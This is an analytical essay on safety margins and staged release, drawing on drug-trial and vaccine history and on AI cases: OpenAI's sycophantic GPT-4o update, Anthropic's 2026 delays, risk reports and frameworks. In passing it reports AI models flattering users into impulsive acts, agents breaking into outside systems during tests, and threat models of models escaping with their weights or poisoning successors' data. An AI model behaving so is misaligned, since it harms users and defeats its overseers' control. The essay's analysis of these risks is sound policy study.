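The British government appointed an expert group, which recommended that in trials of this kind one person receive the first dose and nobody else receive the drug until reactions have had time to develop, as CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports. The European Medicines Agency issued a guideline in 2007 and revised it after a volunteer died in a French trial in 2016. The revised *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks*, in force since February 2018, covers *sentinel dosing*,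 in which one person takes the drug before the first group, and set intervals between doses for the people who follow.

### A complication too rare for the trials

Dosing one person first reveals only harms that appear quickly and affect almost everyone. In August 1998 American regulators approved RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. Health officials recommended it for every infant in the country. By July 1999 they had received reports of 15 cases of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine on 15 October 1999, according to *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches*.

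*Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) puts the risk at about one extra case for every 10,000 vaccinated infants. *Rotavirus Vaccines* gives a range from 1 in 4,670 to 1 in 9,474, and adds that the trials before approval had shown signs of the problem but were too small to establish it. By the rule of three, researchers would have needed about 30,000 vaccinated infants for a 95% chance of seeing at least one extra case at a rate of 1 in 10,000. They would also have had to distinguish that case from natural ones, which occurred at a rate of 18 to 56 a year per 100,000 American infants.

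The next vaccine, Merck's RotaTeq, therefore had to pass a much larger trial. Heyse and colleagues, most of whom worked for Merck, planned to enrol at least 60,000 infants and to add groups of 10,000 if the result was unclear. They enrolled about 70,000 in 11 countries and gave half of them a placebo. Staff contacted the families 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose. A monitoring board compared the two groups throughout and could recommend stopping the trial as soon as the vaccinated infants had significantly more cases. In simulations, a vaccine as risky as RotaShield reached this threshold 85 to 91% of the time, while a harmless one did so 6% of the time.

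RotaTeq passed its trial, with similar numbers of intussusception cases in both groups. But Heyse and colleagues had expected only about eight cases in 60,000 infants, too few to rule out a small increase in risk. Their criterion for success was that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk should be no higher than ten. *Childhood Intussusception* reports that once RotaTeq and a competing vaccine were in wide use, studies in some countries found one or two extra cases per 100,000 infants for each vaccine. A trial of 70,000 infants can't reliably detect an increase that small. Even when a developer stages a release carefully, the rarest harms will appear only at the last stage, so someone has to keep looking for them then.

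The trial was also designed around intussusception, a complication that doctors already knew about from RotaShield. It had precise stopping rules for intussusception because the disease has a clear definition and a known period of risk. Merck's staff collected data on other illnesses too, but no stopping rule could have been as precise for a harm that nobody had identified.

### The update that testers doubted

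On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's decision to release an update to GPT-4o. The automated evaluations looked good. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one, the small group with the update seemed to like it. However, some of the experienced staff who talk to each new model reported that this one "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI relied on the evaluations and the A/B test over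 the testers' impressions and released the update.

By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI had therefore used a small first stage, but it did not help. The A/B test measured how much people liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery, so d, as defined for the soil additive, was close to zero. A longer test with the same measurements might only have made the company more confident. The training had a similar weakness, because OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals. It thinks this helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

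OpenAI could reverse the release because it runs the model on its own computers. This lowers the value of waiting, since a company that can withdraw a product loses less by discovering a problem late. However, OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour raises concerns about mental health and risky behaviour, and restoring the old model could not undo anything users had already done with the new one's encouragement.

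OpenAI then changed how it decides on launches. Behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and personality can now block a release, as other safety problems could before. The company committed to blocking launches on the strength of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. It added evaluations for sycophancy, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an early "alpha" stage for some releases, in which users could volunteer to give feedback. The commitment on testers' impressions matters most for unrecognised risk, because a tester can notice that something is odd without having a category for it. But OpenAI did not say how strong a tester's doubt must be to block a launch. Testers probably feel uneasy about many models that turn out to be fine, and a manager with a deadline could still dismiss a particular doubt as too weak.

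### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic was taking on its own. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

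Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Amodei, the CEO, said Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

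As an experiment, the company also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei proposed a law that would require every frontier developer to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a government agency extend the wait. The purpose is to slow the cycle in which each model helps to build a stronger one.

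The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, added these measures to its model of AI progress, and Lifland (2026) reports the results in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and most of the progress continues with it. The waits have more effect because they apply to one model after another.

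| Measure | Estimated postponement | What people would have to learn or finish in the time |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days | Whether skilled attackers can still steal the weights; whether new alignment methods work on existing models |
| 14-day wait, kept up for every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work | Whether the model deceives its users or sabotages research in tasks short enough to finish and check in a fortnight |
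| 60 to 90-day wait, for every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months; 3.5 to 5 months | How the model behaves on long tasks, with memory and in large groups; whether outside evaluators reach the same conclusions |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got comparable results for the arrival of superintelligence, with a delay of 37 days for the shorter wait. They explain that researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. But they used the same AI Futures Project model as Lifland, so their figures don't independently support Lifland's.

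These estimates measure how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, whereas option value depends on whether people learn enough during the delay to change what they do next. Six weeks of security work could be worth a great deal even if it postponed dangerous capabilities by a single day, provided that it put protections in place before the new weights existed. The work would be worth little if Anthropic were going to start in January whatever it found. The company could show that the delay serves a purpose by stating in advance which results would make it wait longer.

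Outsiders also cannot tell how much of the delay is a real change of plan. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim made so publicly.

Two weeks is a short time in which to find the kinds of problems that have mattered most. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), the forum author annawang observes that problems involving groups of agents, long tasks and memory are harder to find in a short period, and suggests that the wait may have to lengthen as models improve. The incidents of 2026 support this. Anthropic did not find a January break-in by one of its models until August, so even a 90-day wait would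 have ended months too early. OpenAI, by contrast, had warnings in time before the Hugging Face attack but continued testing.

A delay of the same length may also be more useful later. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that extra time is most valuable when models are very capable, because moving too fast is then more dangerous and the models can do more of the safety research. It proposes that companies wait nine months after training a model before using it for AI research. The public would then probably use each model before it helped to build the next, so many more people would have a chance to find its faults.

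### Where small steps and waiting fail

**Slow harms.** A check between stages can find only the harms that have appeared by then. In one example from Attarwala, researchers gave fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, to 43 patients for two or four weeks and at first saw no sign of liver damage. In the 13th week of the next trial, a patient's liver suddenly failed. The doctors stopped the drug for everyone, but the damage continued. Five patients died, and two others survived only because they received liver transplants. Smaller groups would have reduced the number of deaths, but the researchers would have had to watch the first patients for several months before treating more to discover the danger in time. Some possible harms from AI, such as a gradual loss of skills among people who rely on it, could take years to appear.

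**Published weights.** A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, as OpenAI did. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, remove the safeguards and train the model further, so publication is a full-scale release that can't be reversed. The developer can still offer the model through its own service first, but people who later modify the weights may bring out abilities that no user of the service saw.

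A staged release that begins with the first customers starts too late for some dangers. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reviews a year in which AI agents reached external systems while companies were still testing the agents. Anthropic's 14-day wait covers only research on capabilities, so it would not stop the company from using a new model for other work during those days. annawang's stricter proposal would require a developer to register each version of a model with an auditor and use it only for safety testing for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90.

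Testing can also proceed in stages. A developer could run one agent, read everything it did, and only then run ten, then a hundred, then a thousand. Sentinel dosing in drug trials is an imperfect guide because one volunteer's reaction does not depend on the other volunteers. Agents can recruit one another, so the larger groups would need their own checks.

**Forgone benefits.** After RotaShield was withdrawn, new vaccines took eight years of research to reach the market. Before vaccines, rotavirus killed between 352,000 and 592,000 people a year, mostly in poor countries. If RotaShield had prevented one in a hundred of those deaths, it would have saved at least 28,000 lives over the eight years. Doctors would have had to vaccinate about 280 million infants to cause 28,000 cases of intussusception, and most cases are treatable if the child reaches a hospital in time. The withdrawal was easier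 to defend for the United States, where few children die of rotavirus, than for the world as a whole.

AI developers make a similar argument about medicine. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he regards a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause might be irreversible because investors would leave and restarting progress would be very difficult. If that is right, waiting would not preserve the option to proceed later. The argument concerns a general pause, though, and gives little reason to avoid waiting two weeks or even three months for each model.

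**Rivals.** Suppose another company has a version of the soil additive with a 20% chance of doing the damage, rather than 10%, and will sell it only if the first company holds back. The rival's version has an expected value of £20 million. Even if waiting a year were certain to reveal any danger in the first company's product, waiting would be worse for society if the rival was more than about 23% likely to sell its version. But if the rival would sell regardless, hurrying would not prevent that.

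Anthropic's supporters have the first kind of rival in mind. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagines an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic moves quickly and a 60% chance if a competitor does, and concludes that stopping alone would be a mistake. These percentages are only illustrative, and any developer can find reasons to think it is the careful one. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) rejects this reasoning altogether and argues that a company on course to destroy the world should delay unconditionally. He also calculates that a 14-day delay for each of six further generations of models would add up to only 84 days.

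Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those estimates, a company could wait 14 days, and perhaps 90, without being overtaken. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which is longer than any company's lead and so would probably require an agreement between countries. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means for such an agreement.

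## What do AI developers and regulators now allow for risks their tests miss?

A developer that goes ahead with a model instead of waiting can still allow for errors in its assessment. The EU's code of practice for AI models explicitly calls for a safety margin, but most developers' own policies don't set one, and American law relies heavily on those policies.

### The EU's margin without a number

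The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a category meant to cover frontier models. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, expected it to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had all signed the code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must comply with the Act in some other way.

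Under the safety chapter, a developer lists the systemic risks from its model, estimates each one and decides whether it is acceptable. Every list must include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Measure 4.1 requires the decision to include a safety margin for changes in the source of the risk (users may make the model more capable after the tests), errors in the assessment, and safeguards that fail. For assessment errors, the measure mentions the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which is the idea behind NASA's multiplier K. Measure 4.2 allows the developer to proceed only if the risks are acceptable with the margin included.

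NASA's table specified which K managers should use, whereas the code requires only an "appropriate" margin. The developer may also express its estimates in words such as "moderate", which can't be multiplied by a number. It could instead apply the margin to test scores. For example, if a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 80% of some set of hacking tasks, the developer could add safeguards once a model scores 50%. But it would need to know roughly how much the tests understate the model's ability. On the buffer-overflow tests, better scaffolding alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by much more than 30 points, so that margin would have been far too small.

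The margin applies to risks that the developer has identified, so it can compensate for underappreciated risks but does little about unknown ones. Measure 3.2 addresses unknown risks by requiring open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours". But this testing is part of the analysis of each identified risk, so a developer could comply by looking for surprises only within categories such as cyberattacks and weapons. Testers may still come across something outside those categories.

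Developers must also keep monitoring for risks after release. They have to update their risk report if a serious incident or near miss involves their model "or a similar model", so the Hugging Face break-in was a reason for OpenAI's competitors to re-examine their own assessments.

Measure 7.2 requires developers to describe their margins in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Developers have to publish only summaries, so outsiders may never learn how large the margins are. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. It will need experts to judge whether a margin is appropriate. When the code came out, its drafters urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They also wanted a team to follow developments at the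 frontier, because nobody had that job.

### Three developers, three lists

A developer's safety framework normally begins with a list of severe dangers. The lists of three leading developers differ:

| Danger | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Removed in February 2026 | Under study | Yes |
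| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation of people | No | Removed in April 2025 | Added in September 2025 |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI that acts against its developer | Yes | Under study | Yes, as an exploratory category |

A developer can easily find some of its own omissions by comparing its list of dangers with other companies' lists, though this won't reveal a danger that everyone has missed.

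Some risks are left out deliberately. Anthropic's framework covers only catastrophes on the scale of "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and cyberattacks alone may not qualify. But the most serious AI incidents of 2026 were cyberattacks, including four break-ins by Anthropic's own models.

Companies leave other dangers out of their frameworks because they don't understand them well enough. In its March 2025 framework, Anthropic left out persuasion because it was "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments". Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it can measure it, and places less tractable ones in a separate category for research. Writing detailed rules only for dangers that companies can test for makes sense, but it gives the weakest protection against the dangers they understand least.

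The companies do allow for some error about listed dangers. Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" for its tests, meant to warn staff before a model reaches a dangerous level. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Slowing a release because safety is unproven is a real precaution, but OpenAI could take it only because cyberattacks were on its list.

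### How Anthropic's buffer disappeared

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a numerical margin in September 2023. The company measured progress in "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Its tests were meant to give a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach a dangerous level. Anthropic would test again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, so a model that had only just passed one test would still be a factor of 1.5 short of the dangerous level at the next.

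Anthropic's sixfold buffer lasted 13 months. In October 2024 the company disclosed on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026) that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that gap. It had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions" because its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence. It thought the danger was minimal while capabilities were improving smoothly. The new policy replaced the number with informal estimates of how much capability further progress would add, and a duty to argue that each model was far enough from the thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its changelog that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine "the precise buffer we should require".

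Toxicologists' factor of 100 also has a weak basis, but they kept it, and outsiders can at least check whether an assessor has applied it. An informal estimate may be more accurate if the people making it are careful, but much too small if they rush.

In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped a more general promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels" (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025). Version 3.0 of the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the most dangerous levels, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models won't cause a catastrophe, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone. It does promise that if it has a clear lead with a model capable of automating or dramatically speeding up AI research, it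 will delay for as long as the lead lasts.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, requires a Risk Report every three to six months instead of a numerical buffer. In it, Anthropic must explain how it chose the dangers it assessed, estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and say whether the benefits justify that risk. Since May 2026 the policy has also had a narrower threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The threshold previously covered models that could "significantly help" people trying to make these weapons, but now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic said the change would track the threat better. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, according to Anthropic, its models may now give such people significant help but do not meet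 the new threshold.

The new definition may well be more accurate, but NASA's engineers also had technical reasons for judging damaged O-rings against a new limit. A developer that changes a threshold as its models approach it should show that it would have chosen the new one before it had a model to release.

### What Anthropic's reports concede

Anthropic limited its first Risk Report, in February 2026, to "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks": sabotage by AI models, automated research, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons threat. It rated all four "low" or "very low". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk, partly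 because the sample was small and earlier research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately.

Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. By the next report, on 14 August, it had found that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters had not been running on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and exchanged some 133 million messages with the models. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the recording of suspicious messages, so nobody received a warning.

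Anthropic then had a Claude model search every message that people had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse. They concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have caused harm, but raised their rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". They also wrote that the discovery suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

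That is the right inference to draw from a surprise, and few companies publish it. The case also shows that an unrecognised risk can be unrelated to a model's capabilities. The model was behaving normally, but the February assessors had not considered that harm could occur on the contractors' platforms. No evaluation of the model would have revealed the mistake, though an audit of where the filters were running might have.

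Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating, but chose the higher one because of uncertainty after the year's security incidents. This is a kind of safety margin, but the scale has no numbers, so readers can't tell whether one step up means the risk is twice as high or a hundred times as high.

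The August report includes an explicit allowance for misalignment that nobody has found. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes how Anthropic separates known misalignment from two unknown kinds: one that would affect a model's behaviour widely and one that would appear only in particular circumstances. For each, the calculation is

risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

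This resembles the catch-all that Steele and Stefánsson discuss. Anthropic considers the first unknown kind very unlikely because testing would probably have revealed it. It is less confident about the second kind, and Mowshowitz finds the argument about that kind weak because it relies mostly on past experience.

Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, disagrees most with the claim that Anthropic's analysis of threats is sufficient. Anthropic examines eight ways a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe, such as poisoning its successors' training data or escaping with its own weights. He accepts that these are worth examining. But Anthropic designed its safeguards with these eight in mind, so success against them is weak evidence that the safeguards would work against a ninth. A fairer test would use threats the designers had not considered, much as developers test a model on questions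 left out of its training data.

The evidence may also be getting weaker. One of the models covered, the unreleased Model 2, was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios quotes Anthropic as "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability. A test can't measure how much the latest model has improved if every new model gets nearly full marks.

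### What the frameworks score

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, compared the frameworks of twelve developers with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, with a quotation and a reason for every score. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

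The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion:

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Companies could therefore improve their governance a great deal by copying one another. Copying would help less with risk analysis, where even their best practices combined would score only 39%.

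Most of the companies scored close to zero for commitments to look for unknown risks. They concentrated on fixed categories such as weapons and cyberattacks, and had no defined process for noticing new ones. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. A company without a safety threshold also can't set a margin using NASA's rule, which divides that threshold by K.

These scores measure what companies have promised in writing. A company may do open-ended testing without committing to it, or make a commitment and ignore it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involved judgement. Their criteria come from a framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, helped write, so a company with a different but reasonable approach might score badly. The scores also predate Anthropic's February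 2026 rewrite, which added the Risk Reports but weakened the promise to pause, so its score might now be higher or lower.

None of this suggests that the near-zero scores for unknown risks result from the scoring method. It would take a company very little effort to state in writing that it will search for new dangers, and most had not done so.

### Do the frameworks imply too much confidence?

Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a broader criticism in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, written for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, though the views in the paper are the writers' own. They compare AI development to walking through a minefield, where a good plan would avoid the mines one can detect, improve the detector, and allow for the mines it still misses. In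 the five frameworks they reviewed, they found some effort to avoid detectable risks, less to improve detection, and almost none to allow for risks that go undetected.

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to look for unknown categories of catastrophic risk "as they emerge". Collman and colleagues reply that a danger may cause harm before anyone has identified it, so the company also needs protection in the meantime. Anthropic's March 2025 policy required a compelling case that no unevaluated threat carried substantial risk. Collman and colleagues point out that Anthropic set persuasion aside in the same policy because nobody understood it well enough, and they argue that poor understanding cannot show that a risk is small.

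They want each developer to publish an estimate of the total risk, including risks it has not identified. The developer would also publish the chance that its tests miss something, how reliable its safeguards are and how much risk it will accept. They think a guess is better than no number because other people can challenge it.

The evidence for any particular K is weak even for rockets, and there is none for AI models. A company could also choose a small number and use its apparent precision to reassure people. But a company that launches a model has already judged that the remaining risk is small enough, whether or not it says so. Publishing a range, with the reasoning behind it, would let others see how much that judgement depends on the danger being on the list.

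Collman and colleagues believe that an honest estimate would show AI development to be too dangerous to continue, but someone who thinks the risk is much lower could still accept their argument about disclosure. Some of their evidence is out of date. They reviewed frameworks from December 2023 to March 2025, and Anthropic has since begun to discuss unknown misalignment and publish overall risk ratings, though it still gives those ratings in words.

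### The case for flexible promises

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, defended the move away from "hard commitments". Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Strict rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

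Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), at first disliked the change but came to view it more favourably. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they argue that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and earlier versions of the policy let it relax its safeguards if a competitor did not match them. They value the Risk Reports because these cover models used only inside the company and explain why Anthropic decided to proceed.

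They also worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks and that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the extra reporting. Anthropic mostly judges itself. Its policy requires an outside review only if the report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated research and the report leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can ask for a review at any time, but it had not asked for a review of the August report.

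Flexibility helps with unrecognised risks, an advantage that this debate tends to neglect. A rule of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y" works only for an X that somebody has thought of, while a company free to respond to anything can also respond to a surprise. Anthropic's delay of its next training run in November 2026 shows that it sometimes uses that freedom, but nobody can hold it to account if it doesn't. A developer could keep the flexibility and reduce this problem by promising to stop and investigate whenever something unexpected and serious enough happens, without specifying in advance what that might be.

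Another useful provision in Anthropic's original policy was a promise to manage the company's finances so that it could afford a pause. Collman and colleagues note that no other framework they reviewed had this provision, and that Anthropic later removed it. Money set aside for a pause would work like a management reserve.

### American rules and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

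Neither law prescribes a margin for unrecognised risk. Penalties for breaking one's own framework may discourage a company from including one, because a promise to treat every risk as five times its estimate is easier for the state to enforce than a promise of "appropriate" caution. Anthropic now keeps a separate document for its legal obligations, so its voluntary policy can be more ambitious than what it has to defend in court.

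Incident reports are more useful because they could eventually provide the record of past surprises that the AI field lacks, but they depend on the developer noticing the incident. Anthropic found three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests, but there was a fourth. After the company disclosed the break-ins, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether the three were the only ones.

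The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

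Auditors are good at checking whether controls work as described, so they could have helped with the contractors' platforms, where everyone assumed a filter was running when it was not. They would be less likely to notice a danger for which the company has no control, unless their contract requires them to look for such dangers and gives them enough access to find them.

### A limit on general capability

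All these rules start from lists of dangers or from the controls against them. OpenAI has instead proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted developers to agree on these limits, which would change over time. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

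Such a limit could reduce unknown risks because it applies without anyone having to name a danger. More capable models can probably do harm in more ways, including ways their developers have not imagined. Pausing at each level would also give people time to discover problems before the next one. But the safeguards a developer demonstrated at each level would still mostly address dangers it knew about.

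The proposal needs a measure of general capability, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability, p, to each word (or part of a word) before seeing it. Then

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 in 8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Perplexity is attractive because it changes smoothly as models improve, whereas scores on ordinary tests stop being informative once models answer nearly everything correctly.

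Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

The first objection is especially serious for a limit meant to guard against surprises. Two models may predict text equally well, yet one may be far better at long tasks because of later training or because it has better tools and more time to think. A limit on perplexity alone would miss those gains and give companies a reason to look for more of them.

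A developer could game the measure by making its model slightly worse at predicting the chosen text while leaving its other abilities intact. Regulators could make this harder by keeping the text secret and testing the model at several stages of training. They could also combine perplexity with tests of long tasks, but this would bring back the problem of choosing which abilities to test. Kaplan did not reject the idea of measuring general capability, and he published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate.

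## How could an AI deployment decision budget for risks no test can detect?

An AI developer could combine NASA's multiplier with the kinds of reserves that builders and insurers hold. As an example, suppose a company has trained an agent that can work alone in customers' computer systems for days. The company and all numbers in this example are hypothetical.

### The worked budget

The board sets its safety threshold before anyone calculates the risk, so that nobody can adjust the threshold to fit the answer. It will accept at most a 1% chance that the model causes $1 billion or more of damage in its first year. The directors also check the long-run risk. If the company released four models a year for ten years, each exactly at the threshold, the chance of at least one such disaster would be about one in three. The directors accept this risk, but if they found it intolerable, they would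 need a stricter threshold.

Staff then estimate the known risk of three options and multiply each total by K.

| Chance of $1 billion of damage in the first year (illustrative) | Release to everyone | Release to 1,000 selected firms | Testing inside the company only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use the model in a cyberattack | 0.14% | 0.03% | 0 |
| Agents damage systems while doing ordinary work | 0.10% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
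| Thieves steal the model's weights | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| Someone uses the model to help make a biological weapon | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0 |
| **Known risk** | 0.30% | 0.12% | 0.04% |
| Total if K = 2 | 0.60% | 0.24% | 0.08% |
| Total if K = 5 | 1.50%, too high | 0.60% | 0.20% |
| Total if K = 10 | 3.00%, too high | 1.20%, too high | 0.40% |

If K is 2, the company can still release the model to everyone. If K is 5, it can release it only to the selected firms, and if K is 10, it has to keep the model inside the company.

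The directors don't need an exact K to use this table. Dividing the threshold by the known risk gives the limit on K, which must be below 3.3 for a general release and below 8.3 for a release to selected firms. The directors therefore have to judge whether the real risk could be more than about three times the estimate. The company's new technology, tight schedule and commercial goals match the conditions for a K of about 5 in NASA's table, so they choose the release to selected firms.

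Using the same K for all three options is a simplification. K may be highest where staff assume that nothing can get out. The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere in 2026 happened during developers' own tests, even though testing inside the company looks like the safest option.

### Four reserves and their rules

The margin between 0.60% and 1% is only a number and would not help anyone deal with a surprise, so the company also keeps four things in reserve that it can use.

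*Capability headroom* is the gap between what the safeguards have handled in tests and what the company lets the model do. The company's monitoring worked on tasks of up to 40 hours, but customers may set tasks of no more than 10 hours. The time reserve is a period before each wider release when no team has work scheduled. Response capacity consists of investigators with no other urgent duties and a way to withdraw the model from every customer within an hour. The financial reserve is for compensating victims, and for paying staff if the company has to stop selling the model.

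| Reserve (illustrative size) | Who may release it | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability headroom: a 10-hour limit on tasks | The safety board, with an outside reviewer's written agreement, in steps, after 90 days without an unexplained incident | After any unlisted behaviour, retraining or powerful new tool, the limit returns to 10 hours until staff have repeated the tests |
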